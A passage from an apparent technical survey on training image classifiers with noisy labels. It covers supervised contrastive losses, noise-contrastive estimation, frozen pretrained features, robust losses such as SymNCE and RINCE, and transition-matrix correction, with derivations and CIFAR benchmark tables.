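SimCLR never uses class labels, so wrong labels can't affect its features. But without labels, it also treats other images of the same class as negatives, pushing their features apart. On CIFAR-10, about one in ten negatives is from the same class as the image it is compared with.

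Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), by Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, uses the labels to choose partners. The positives for a view i are its twin and all views of other images with the same label. If P(i) is the set of positives, |P(i)| their number and z the vector after the projection head, the loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ ln [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ],

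where the outer sum runs over the positives p and the inner sum over every view a in the batch except i itself. *SINCERE* (2023) describes this as an NCE task in which the other classes play the part of the noise distribution, and notes that the justification for SupCon was mainly its empirical success. With correct labels the success was real: a 200-layer network reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best cross-entropy result for that network.

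Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging over the positives inside the logarithm, and the accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. The difference comes from the gradients. With the average outside, each positive has the same target probability, 1/|P(i)|. With the average inside, a positive's target grows with its current similarity to the image, so the loss pulls only weakly on distant positives. This is a drawback when labels are correct, but a distant positive may also be a mislabelled image. The version of SupCon that works best on clean data therefore gives mislabelled positives as much weight as true ones.

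### Class labels as the candidates

NCE can also estimate label probabilities directly. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studied this for language models, where the classes are the tens of thousands of possible next words and a softmax over all of them is slow. For images, the input x is a picture, and the candidates are its recorded label and K other labels drawn from a known distribution n(y). The network gives label y the score s(x, y), and training minimises InfoNCE with the corrected score s(x, y) − ln n(y).

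The earlier derivation carries over with labels in place of images. The best corrected score satisfies

exp(s(x, y) − ln n(y)) ∝ p(y | x) / n(y).

Multiplying both sides by n(y) gives exp(s(x, y)) ∝ p(y | x), so a softmax over the plain scores gives the posterior. Ma and Collins prove that this holds for any number of negatives, even one, provided that the network can represent the true posterior and has enough data. The original yes-or-no form of NCE also requires the network's scores to account for a separate normalising constant for each input. Ma and Collins show that it can otherwise converge to wrong probabilities. With many negatives, both forms become as accurate as maximum likelihood.

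### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Nothing in the derivation mentions an image's true class. The posterior p(y | x) is the distribution of whatever labels the training set contains, so with wrong labels the network's scores converge to the noisy posterior. Hugger and Uhlmann (2024), in *Towards noise contrastive estimation with soft targets for conditional models*, work out a case that matches symmetric noise. They replace a share ε of the labels with random draws from a distribution ξ(y), and find that the recovered posterior is

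(1 − ε) p(y | x) + ε ξ(y).

If ξ is uniform over ten classes, ε equals the stated noise rate when a randomly drawn label can be the true class. If the draw excludes the true class, a stated rate of 40% corresponds to ε = 0.44. With ε = 0.44, for the blurry picture that is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, NCE would converge to 0.38 and 0.27, the same noisy posterior that cross-entropy would reach.

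The original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can't be recovered from the recorded labels alone. A second dataset could have no label errors but a picture so blurry that it really is a cat with probability about 0.38, a dog with probability about 0.27 and each of the other eight classes with probability about 0.04. Its labels would have exactly the same distribution, so no method could tell the two cases apart, however many such labels it had. Recovering the clean posterior requires either knowing the noise rates, so that the transition matrix can be inverted, or having some trusted labels.

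The correction term matters when noise changes the size of the classes. Under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 6% of the recorded labels are "truck" and 14% are "automobile". A truck's noisy posterior is 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "automobile". If the negatives follow the label frequencies and the correction is left out, the scores instead estimate p(y | x) / n(y), which is 10 for "truck" and 2.9 for "automobile". This favours the true class much more strongly. It would still favour "truck" at 60% noise, when the noisy posterior points to "automobile". But this benefit depends on the noise running in one direction. Cats and dogs swap labels with each other, so their classes keep their size and dividing by the frequencies does not change their relative scores.

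Wrong labels affect SupCon by changing which images it pairs as positives. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, with wrong labels drawn from the other nine classes, two images that share a recorded label also share a true class only about 38% of the time. In a simplified version with one positive per image and negatives drawn from the whole dataset, the best score for images x and x′ is proportional to the sum over labels y of p(y | x) p(y | x′) / p(y), where every probability refers to recorded labels.

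| Symmetric noise, CIFAR-10 | Two unmistakable cats | An unmistakable cat and dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 3.8 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.99 |

A value of 1 means the two images are no more likely to be partners than a random pair. Two cats still score higher than a cat and a dog at every noise rate, but at 80% noise the difference is so small that a network would need a very large number of pairs to learn it. The best score also changes with the noise rate. This agrees with *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that InfoNCE with labels is not robust to label noise and adds a term to fix this.

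These results all assume unlimited data. On a finite training set, NCE on labels does not protect against memorisation, because with many negatives its loss differs from cross-entropy only by a constant.

### Soft targets

A soft target spreads probability over several classes instead of giving it all to one. Label smoothing, for example, takes 10% of the probability from the recorded class and shares it equally among all classes. Cross-entropy accepts such targets directly, but InfoNCE needs a single positive label. Hugger and Uhlmann solve this by averaging scores. If an image has soft target α, with a probability αᵢ for each class i, its combined score is

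S(α) = Σᵢ αᵢ [s(x, i) − ln n(i)],

and the loss is the cross-entropy of picking S(α) from a set that also contains the scores S(η) for the soft targets η of the other images in the batch. When every target puts all its weight on one class, this is ordinary InfoNCE on labels.

The derivation assumes random soft targets drawn from a particular distribution. Because drawing them is slow with many classes, the method uses the class probabilities in their place. The proof that the scores recover a posterior therefore doesn't cover the loss the method uses, and the support for that loss comes from experiments.

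The first experiment compared plain InfoNCE with cross-entropy on artificial points from 20 overlapping groups, with labels drawn from known probabilities. The two did equally well when the groups were well separated, but as the overlap grew, cross-entropy's error in estimating the probabilities rose much faster. Hugger and Uhlmann attribute this to cross-entropy's assumption that each point has one certain class. That explanation is doubtful because each of the 1,600 points appeared about 20 times with separately drawn labels, and over repeated draws cross-entropy is also lowest at the true probabilities. The labels in this test were ambiguous but never wrong, so it provides little evidence about label noise.

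They then trained a vision transformer that had been pretrained on unlabelled images. This type of network processes an image as a sequence of patches. The soft targets came from label smoothing and two techniques that blend pairs of images along with their labels. In the "random draw" row below, each label is a single class drawn from the soft target. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

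| Loss | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, single labels | 82.35 | 82.63 | 90.84 |
| Cross-entropy, soft targets | 83.85 | 83.67 | 90.74 |
| InfoNCE, single labels | 82.52 | 82.72 | 90.75 |
| InfoNCE, random draw | 82.96 | 82.77 | 89.82 |
| InfoNCE, soft targets | 83.54 | 83.86 | 90.80 |

Soft targets helped both cross-entropy and InfoNCE on ImageNet and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of it, and neither loss was clearly better. On CIFAR-100, four of the five results are within 0.1 points of each other, or ten test images. Batch size mattered more. With the smallest batch on Tiny ImageNet, soft-target InfoNCE was 4.2 points behind soft-target cross-entropy, because a small batch supplies few negatives.

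The test in the random-draw row comes closest to training on wrong labels, because some of the drawn labels are classes that the image doesn't show. On CIFAR-100, its top-1 accuracy was about one point lower than that of InfoNCE on single labels, but its top-5 accuracy was the highest of any loss, at 98.78% against 98.40% for InfoNCE on single labels. On ImageNet, the random draws helped slightly. The noise was mild, though, and if the draws change every time an image comes up, the network can't memorise them as it can a fixed wrong label.

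Hugger and Uhlmann also measured calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two was 2.9% for soft-target InfoNCE and 15.8% for soft-target cross-entropy. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the best cross-entropy model had the smaller gap, 6.3% against 7.7%. They measured calibration against correct labels. A network perfectly calibrated to labels with 40% symmetric noise would assign a "cat" probability of only 0.6 to a clear image of a cat, so a method that treats low confidence as a sign of a wrong label has to allow for the noise rate.

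## Does contrastive learning give features that survive wrong labels?

Contrastive features survive wrong labels when they are learned without labels. SimCLR produces the same features whether 0% or 80% of the labels are wrong, so label noise can harm only the classifier later trained on those features. SupCon lacks this protection because it picks positive pairs by recorded label. Researchers have tried to add it with losses that tolerate noise and filters that reject suspect pairs.

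### Why a final layer resists noise

The usual way to use label-free features is to freeze the network and train only a new last layer, a linear classifier, on the recorded labels. This layer can only weight existing features, so it can't create one for the lighting artefact that sets one mislabelled cat apart from the others. A linear classifier is guaranteed to fit any labelling only if it has about as many features as there are training images. ResNet-50, a common network, supplies 2,048 features, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

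Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, explain why contrastive features in particular suit this arrangement. They assume that each class consists of sub-classes, as fruit consists of apples and oranges, and that two altered views are far more likely to come from the same photograph if they belong to the same sub-class. They stack the features of all the images into a matrix and study its singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. Contrastive training gives one large singular value per sub-class, and the rest sum to almost zero. The strong directions also line up with the true classes. A linear classifier learns quickly along strong directions and hardly at all along weak ones, so it learns the true classes but barely fits randomly scattered wrong labels, which don't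 line up with any strong direction.

Their bound covers a classifier trained with squared error and a penalty β on large weights, when noise of variance σ² disturbs the labels. With n images and m sub-classes, the expected error against the true labels is at most

(β/(1 + β))² + σ² × (m/n) × 1/(1 + β)² + terms that vanish as the sub-classes become fully distinct.

If CIFAR-10 had five sub-classes per class, m/n would be 50/50,000, or 0.001, so the noise would almost average out. But one of the vanishing terms is proportional to σ²/β, so the noise still matters when sub-classes overlap and the penalty is weak. The theorem assumes that contrastive training reaches its best possible solution, and it applies to error on the training images. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, this error closely tracked the error on new images.

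### The argument for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, go further and argue that, given good features, one can train the last layer as if every label were right. Their theory rests on a quantity called relative signal strength. For an image x, take the gap between the most likely class and some other class j in the noisy posterior, divide it by the same gap in the clean posterior, and keep the smallest ratio over all j:

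M(x) = minⱼ [max p̃ − p̃(j)] / [max p − p(j)],

where p is the clean posterior and p̃ the noisy one. If an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its recorded label is drawn with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, M is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3. If the most likely recorded label is a wrong class, M is zero. Symmetric noise shrinks every gap by the same factor, so M is 1 − rC/(C − 1) for every image, with noise rate r and C classes. On CIFAR-10 that comes to 0.56 at 40% noise and 0.11 at 80%.

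Suppose that M exceeds some value κ for all but a share ε of the images. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method with access only to noisy labels can guarantee an error closer to the best possible than about

ε(C − 1)/C + (a constant)/(κ√n).

They also prove that minimising the errors on the noisy labels comes within about ε + √(V/n)/κ, where V measures how flexible the classifier is. The two bounds nearly match, so no method can do much better in the worst case. A method may still do better on a particular problem by exploiting its structure.

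Fixing the features lowers V in the second bound, because only a linear layer is then trained. A large network has such a high V that the bound is too loose to be useful. Symmetric noise below 90% on ten classes makes ε zero, but the factor 1/κ remains. By this bound, a classifier needs about 3.2 times as many images at 40% noise as with clean labels, and 81 times as many at 80%.

To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a very large outside image collection. They fitted a logistic regression to CIFAR-N's noisy human labels and chose its settings by cross-validation on those same labels. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 version, where about 40% of labels are wrong, it reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly below the 96.3% of the best specialised method, ProMix. On CIFAR-100, with a similar error rate, it reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for ProMix.

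The lead over ProMix came from pretraining on images outside CIFAR. When Zhu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained contrastively on the CIFAR images alone, the same recipe reached 87.8% and 58.0%, well behind ProMix on both. Another experiment gives stronger support for ignoring the noise. They kept the DINOv2 features and replaced cross-entropy with four noise-robust alternatives, which scored between 95.5% and 96.7% on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels. On CIFAR-100, none of them beat cross-entropy.

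The recipe loses accuracy where the theory predicts it will. With artificial instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.2% at 30% noise, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. As the noise rate rises, more images probably have a wrong class as their most likely label. This raises ε, and more data can't fix that increase.

### Freezing the features or training them further

Fine-tuning trains the whole network, not just the last layer, on the recorded labels. With clean labels this helps, because the features adapt to the task. On their human-labelled data, Zhu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training only the last layer. In the fine-tuned rows, they trained the last layer first and then the whole network. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

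| Features | Training on labels | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive, CIFAR images | Last layer only | 92.5 | 87.9 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive, CIFAR images | Fine-tuned | 94.1 | 65.0 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Last layer only | 96.1 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Fine-tuned | 98.2 | 67.4 | 90.0 | 64.8 |

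Fine-tuning gained about two points on clean CIFAR-10 but lost more than 20 on the noisy version, so starting from good features evidently does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels.

Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning*, reached the opposite conclusion because they trained with methods designed for noisy labels. One method, co-learning, compares two branches of a network to find suspect labels and requires the noise rate as an input. Starting from SimCLR features on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, it reached 89.9% accuracy with the features frozen and 93.6% with fine-tuning. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 62.3% frozen and 73.2% fine-tuned. Fine-tuning stopped helping some methods at the highest noise rates. On CIFAR-10 with 95% noise, generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and mean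 absolute error, scored 89.1% frozen and 83.8% fine-tuned.

In Nodet and colleagues' tables, co-learning from scratch beat frozen features at 20% noise, scoring 93.3% against 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% against 65.0% on CIFAR-100. These results contradict their conclusion that frozen features beat training from scratch as soon as any labels are wrong. Frozen features have a large advantage only when most labels are wrong. At 80% noise, co-learning from scratch reached 49.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on CIFAR-100.

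Keeping fine-tuning short can also limit the damage from wrong labels. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on the target images, then fine-tuned it with plain cross-entropy for ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise it reached 57.2% accuracy, compared with 27.3% from scratch and 33.7% from weights pretrained on ImageNet. With clean labels, the ImageNet weights were slightly better, at 89.4% against 88.6%. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the pretrained network still overfitted, but more slowly. The 57.2% is also far below the roughly 90% that Nodet and colleagues obtained from frozen SimCLR features at the same noise rate. Nodet and colleagues used a larger network, but plain fine-tuning probably also lost much of the benefit of pretraining.

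### Frozen features from large pretrained models

A linear classifier trained on frozen features can still fit wrong labels. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear classifiers on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using features from networks pretrained on ImageNet. With EfficientNet-B0's 1,280 features, accuracy fell from 88.8% with clean labels to 49.0% with 40% symmetric noise. There were only about four images per feature, so the classifier could fit the wrong labels.

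Their next experiment shows where the classifier fitted the wrong labels. They ranked the directions in feature space by how much the images vary along them and let the classifier use only the top ones. The top 40 directions held at least 98.5% of the measured difference between classes, and with about 60 directions, accuracy at 40% noise recovered to 85.0%. Accuracy recovered less with random sets of directions. This matches Xue and colleagues' theory, in which a few strong directions carry the class information and the many weak ones leave room for noise.

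Ordinary regularisation worked better still. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 clean images to choose the strength of the weight penalty, and the classifier reached 85.9% accuracy with all its features. Zhu and colleagues had chosen their penalty using noisy labels. This can work because, if the true label remains the most likely one despite the noise, the better classifier also tends to score higher on a large noisy sample.

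The features must also separate the classes. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, used frozen DINOv2 features on photographs of skin conditions in eight classes, the largest of which has about 54 times as many images as the smallest. A linear classifier's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across the classes, fell from 62.2% on clean labels to 40.9% at 40% symmetric noise. The imbalance makes this noise much worse for the rare classes. Across the whole collection, it would put the rarest class's label on about 740 photographs of common moles and leave only about 140 photographs of that class correctly labeled.

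Li and Wang then kept only the images whose recorded label matched the linear classifier's prediction and trained a two-layer classifier on them. It reached 51.7%, against 45.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on every image. They prefer this filter to the common one that keeps the images with the smallest loss, because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. But when both filters kept the same number of images, the small-loss filter selected a higher share of correct labels under both symmetric noise (95.2% against 82.2%) and asymmetric noise (82.2% against 79.2%). Its drawback is instead that someone must decide how many images to keep.

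CLIP can classify a picture without training labels by comparing it with the written name of each class, so wrong labels can't affect it. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares this approach with prompt tuning, which uses labels to adjust the text input that CLIP receives for each class. Prompt tuning with a noise-robust method was more accurate even with noisy labels, because unreliable labels still contain information that a general-purpose model lacks.

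### How often a shared label means a shared class

SupCon uses that information while it learns the features, but some of the pairs it forms join images of different classes. Under symmetric noise with balanced classes, an image labelled "cat" is a cat with probability 1 − r and belongs to any given other class with probability r/(C − 1). Two images labelled "cat" are both cats with probability (1 − r)². They can also both be dogs, or both frogs, and each of these C − 1 coincidences has probability r²/(C − 1)². The chance that two images with the same recorded label share a true class is therefore

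(1 − r)² + r²/(C − 1).

With ten classes, two images with the same noisy label have the same true class 64% of the time at 20% noise, 38% at 40% and 11% at 80%. Two images picked at random match 10% of the time, so at 80% noise the labels give almost no information about which images share a class. On CIFAR-100, the rate at 80% noise is only 4.6%, but the rate for random pairs is 1%.

Asymmetric noise leaves more same-label pairs that share a true class than symmetric noise does. At the usual 40% setting on CIFAR-10, every image labelled "truck" is a truck, while two images labelled "automobile" share a true class 59% of the time and two labelled "cat" 52% of the time. The average over all images is 73%, higher than at 20% symmetric noise.

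Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SupCon and with SimCLR, then fitted a linear classifier to the same noisy labels. SupCon was more accurate than SimCLR at low noise, but its accuracy fell steeply as the noise grew and eventually dropped below SimCLR's. On CIFAR-10, SupCon's accuracy was 93.1% on clean labels, 80.5% at 40% symmetric noise and 55.6% at 80%. At 40% asymmetric noise it was 87.3%, almost the same as the 87.1% at 20% symmetric noise. These scores reflect damage to both the features and the final classifier, which also learned from wrong labels.

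### Losses that symmetric noise cannot mislead

One remedy is a loss whose best solution stays the same when the labels become noisy. For ordinary classifiers, the condition of Ghosh and colleagues, known as symmetry, is enough: the losses for all C labels add up to a constant c. The proof takes three lines. Write L(y) for the loss when the label is y. Under symmetric noise, the expected loss for an image whose true class is y is

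(1 − r) L(y) + r/(C − 1) × [sum of L(j) over the wrong labels j].

By symmetry, the sum in brackets equals c − L(y), which gives

[1 − rC/(C − 1)] × L(y) + rc/(C − 1).

The noise multiplies the clean loss by a constant and adds another constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, which requires r < (C − 1)/C, the classifier that minimises the clean loss also minimises the noisy loss.

Mean absolute error is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the recorded class probability q, that class contributes 1 − q and the other classes together contribute another 1 − q, so the loss is 2(1 − q). Because the probabilities add up to one, the sum over all labels is 2C − 2 for C classes, or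 18 for ten. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since its sum over ten labels is 23.0 when every class has probability 0.1 and 41.5 when one class has 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each.

Mean absolute error is robust to wrong labels but learns slowly. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2q, where q is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. A mislabelled image with q = 0.05 therefore contributes a tenth of its cross-entropy gradient, which hinders memorisation. But at the start of training on 100 classes, q is near 0.01 for every image, so correctly labelled images contribute only a fiftieth of theirs. In Cui and colleagues' runs, mean absolute error beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, 84.9% to 78.9%. On clean CIFAR-100 it reached only 13.5%, against 64.4% for cross-entropy.

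### A similar condition for pairs

Cui and colleagues derive a matching condition for contrastive losses, in which the "label" is the choice of a positive partner. Wrong labels leave the negatives alone, because these come from the whole dataset whatever their labels. Only the positives change. With balanced classes and symmetric noise, the expected contrastive loss on noisy labels is

κ² × R + (1 − κ²) × ΔR, with κ = 1 − rC/(C − 1).

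R is the loss when each image is paired with a true same-class partner, and ΔR is the loss when the partner is a random image. With noisy labels, a share κ² of the pairs is in effect genuine and the rest are random. On CIFAR-10, κ² is 31% at 40% noise and 1.2% at 80%. If ΔR is the same for every possible set of features, minimising the noisy loss also minimises R.

InfoNCE fails this condition. With very many positives and negatives, and up to a constant, its ΔR is

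−(average similarity) + average of ln(average of exp(similarity)),

where the averages run over random pairs of images. This expression depends on the features. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when each image is equally similar to all others. The random pairs therefore push training towards features that do not tell images apart, and at 80% noise they carry almost all the weight.

SymNCE, the repaired loss, adds a second term that swaps the roles of positives and negatives. This reverse term is the average similarity to the negatives minus the logarithm of the average exp(similarity) over the positives. With random partners, it cancels the InfoNCE expression, which leaves ΔR constant. The reverse term still pulls positives closer and pushes negatives away, but it gives more weight to positives that are already close. At a temperature of 0.5, a positive with similarity 0.9 gets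 about five times the weight of one with similarity 0.1. This emphasis helps because a distant positive is more likely to be mislabelled. On clean labels, Khosla and colleagues had found the same emphasis harmful when they moved SupCon's average inside the logarithm.

The guarantee assumes unlimited positives and negatives and equal weight for both terms. In practice, Cui and colleagues started each run with plain SupCon and chose the weight of the reverse term by validation. On CIFAR-100, the best weight rose from 0.2 with clean labels to 1, the value the theory requires, at high noise.

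RINCE, an earlier robust contrastive loss, works differently. For K negatives, it is

−(1 − λ) exp(s₊) + λ × [sum of exp(s₋) over the negatives],

where s₊ and s₋ are the similarities to the positive and to a negative, divided by the temperature. With a random partner, all the exponentials have the same average, and ΔR is zero if λ = 1/(K + 1). The pull on a positive grows with exp(s₊), so pairs that already agree dominate training, much as confident images do under mean absolute error.

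The table gives Cui and colleagues' test accuracies in per cent. Its first row for each dataset applies the formula for pairs derived above.

| Dataset and loss | Clean | 20% symmetric | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: same-label pairs sharing a true class | 100 | 64 | 38 | 20 | 11 | 73 |
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 41.4 | 82.1 |
| SupCon | 93.1 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
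| SymNCE | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 88.3 |
| RINCE | 86.2 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100: same-label pairs sharing a true class | 100 | 64 | 36 | 16 | 5 | 52 |
| Cross-entropy | 64.4 | 47.2 | 37.3 | 27.3 | 15.1 | 36.3 |
| SupCon | 68.1 | 61.2 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 25.4 | 55.3 |
| SymNCE | 70.3 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 43.4 | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| RINCE | 44.4 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 32.7 |

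SymNCE is more accurate than SupCon at every noise rate, by up to 19 points on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise. But at 80% noise on CIFAR-10, RINCE is almost 20 points ahead of SymNCE. RINCE starts from a much lower accuracy but loses little of it as the noise grows. The comparison may be unfair to RINCE, because Cui and colleagues ran it with λ = 0.01, although in a separate test of four values between 0.08 and 0.11 they found 0.09 to be the best. They regard 0.09 as confirming their formula with K = 10, but do not explain why K should be 10 when a batch holds 512 images.

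When trained on a small subset of Clothing1M, the clothing dataset of Xiao and colleagues, SymNCE reached 65.2%, SupCon 62.5% and RINCE 43.3%. At 80% noise, none of the label-based losses matches the frozen SimCLR features of Nodet and colleagues, which gave about 90% on CIFAR-10 and up to 64% on CIFAR-100. The SimCLR features came from a larger network, which explains part of the difference, but there is little reason to use labels to choose pairs when nearly all the pairs are random.

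### Choosing the pairs

Besides using a loss that tolerates bad pairs, one can remove them. If a filter lowers the noise rate from 40% to 10% among the images it keeps, the share of same-label CIFAR-10 pairs that have the same true class rises from 38% to 81%.

Three methods do this in different ways. MOIT trains with a version of SupCon on blends of images, then treats an image's label as reliable if its nearest neighbours in the learned feature space support it. Sel-CL uses a similar check to find reliably labelled images, builds positive pairs from them, and repeats the process so that better features give better pairs. UniCon splits the training set into probably clean and probably noisy images and applies a label-free contrastive loss to the noisy part, so wrong labels there do no harm. Cui and colleagues' theory suggests why neighbour checks help. Choosing only similar positives raises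 the average similarity in the InfoNCE expression above, which brings ΔR closer to zero. However, the threshold that makes ΔR exactly zero depends on the features, which change throughout training.

*PLReMix* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the published accuracies of these methods, in per cent, beside its own. Each figure is the best test score at any point in training, which overstates the accuracy of every method.

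| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 60.2 | 31.5 |
| MOIT+ | 91.8 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
| Sel-CL+ | 93.9 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 72.4 | 59.6 | 48.8 |
| UniCon | 95.6 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 63.9 | 44.8 |
| PLReMix | 95.7 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 50.2 |

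DivideMix uses no contrastive loss, yet it beats MOIT+ and Sel-CL+ at noise levels up to 80% on both datasets. The contrastive methods consistently beat it only at 90% noise on CIFAR-100, though most also beat it at 90% on CIFAR-10. All five methods combine several techniques, so we can't isolate the effect of choosing pairs from this table.

### When the two losses conflict

Liu and colleagues found that starting DivideMix from SimCLR's features raised its accuracy, but adding SimCLR's loss to DivideMix lowered it. They argue that this happens because the classifier's loss pulls images of two cats together, while SimCLR's loss treats them as negatives and pushes them apart. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, they found that the gradients of the two losses often pointed in opposing directions, and that SimCLR's was frequently larger.

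PLReMix removes the doubtful negatives. For each image, it lists the κ classes to which the network currently gives the highest probability, and it accepts another image as a negative only if their lists share no class. Liu and colleagues start with κ = 3, which is cautious but leaves few negatives, and reduce it to 2 and then 1 as the predictions improve. Early in training, they also add each image's recorded label to its list.

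In their ablation on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, the full method reached 95.1% accuracy, and replacing its contrastive loss with SimCLR's lowered this to 90.4%. The replacement removes both the filtering of negatives and a variant of InfoNCE that suits small batches. With the filter and ordinary InfoNCE, accuracy was 93.6%, so the filter accounts for about three points of the drop and the variant for the rest.

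Another of their tests casts some doubt on the explanation. They dropped the predicted classes and excluded a negative only if it had the same recorded label, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, to 94.7%. Their "80%" noise can redraw the true class, so only 72% of labels are actually wrong, and two images of the same class share a recorded label only about 14% of the time. The rule therefore leaves about 86% of the same-class negatives in place. If these false negatives were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen much further.

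## How can the clean label of an image be estimated?

Researchers estimate clean labels by undoing the noise mathematically with a transition matrix, by setting apart images whose labels a network is slow to fit, or by comparing an image's label with those of images that have similar features. Without trusted labels, all three methods depend on the true class being the most common label among comparable images. They can also go wrong when a model trains on its own estimates and reinforces its mistakes.

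### Inverting the noise

The transition matrix turns the clean posterior into the noisy one, so anyone who knows the matrix and the noisy posterior can calculate backwards. Take a photograph that is a cat with probability 0.90 and a dog with probability 0.10, in a ten-class dataset with 40% symmetric noise. An image keeps its true label with probability 0.6 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.4/9 = 0.044. The recorded label is therefore "cat" with probability

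0.90 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.044 = 0.544.

For "dog" the same sum gives 0.10, and each of the other eight classes gets 0.044. Solving for the clean posterior gives

clean p(j) = 1.8 × noisy p(j) − 0.08,

which turns 0.544 back into 0.90 exactly, apart from rounding. The factor 1.8 is 1/[1 − rc/(c − 1)] for noise rate r and c classes, and it also multiplies any error in the estimate. If a network puts the noisy "cat" probability 0.02 too high, the clean estimate comes out 0.036 too high. At 80% noise the factor is 9. The same photograph then has a noisy "cat" probability of only 0.189, and an error of 0.02 produces a clean estimate of 1.08, which isn't a probability at all.

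Networks that have memorised their labels make much larger errors than that. At 40% noise, an image's true noisy posterior cannot exceed 0.6 for any class, yet a network that has memorised a wrong "dog" label may give it 0.99, and the formula then returns 1.70. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) shows that networks trained on noisy labels do produce impossible values of this kind, and that they are significantly more overconfident than networks trained on clean labels.

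Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Noisy Class Posterior with Part-level Labels for Noisy Label Learning*, attribute part of the error in the estimated noisy posterior to wrong labels that teach the network to rely on misleading features. If a picture of a feathered monkey is labelled "bird", the network learns to focus on the feathers and neglect the monkey's face. They cut five overlapping crops from each image, one at each corner and one in the centre, and use a network trained on the noisy labels to label each crop. Some crops leave out the misleading feature and get different labels. The final network learns to predict these labels along with the recorded label, which lowers the error of its noisy posterior.

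### Forward correction

Patrini and colleagues build the matrix into the loss instead, in one of two ways. Backward correction multiplies the losses for all the classes by the inverse matrix. At 40% symmetric noise on ten classes, it takes 1.72 times the loss for the recorded label and subtracts 0.08 times the loss for each of the other nine. Averaged over the noise, this equals the loss on clean labels. But the negative weights let the loss fall without limit, which makes training unstable.

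Forward correction applies the matrix to the network's output. The network's probabilities p̂ stand for the clean posterior, the matrix T converts them into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that prediction with the label i:

loss = −ln Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ p̂(j).

Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the true matrix and unlimited data, this loss is lowest when p̂ equals the clean posterior. Computing the loss doesn't require inverting the matrix, and at test time one uses p̂ directly. In their experiments, forward correction did better than backward correction.

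Suppose a cat is labeled "dog", and the network assigns probability 0.97 to "cat" and 0.01 to "dog". Ordinary cross-entropy is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If a dog is labeled "dog" with probability 0.6 and an image of any other class with probability 0.044, forward correction predicts the label "dog" with probability 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.044 = 0.05, so the loss is 3.0. The gradient shrinks much more. In ordinary training, the gradient for the "dog" score is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Forward correction replaces the 1 with the reverse posterior, the probability that the image is a dog given both its label and the network's prediction. This is 0.006/0.05 = 0.12, so the gradient is 0.01 − 0.12 = −0.11.

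### Where the matrix comes from

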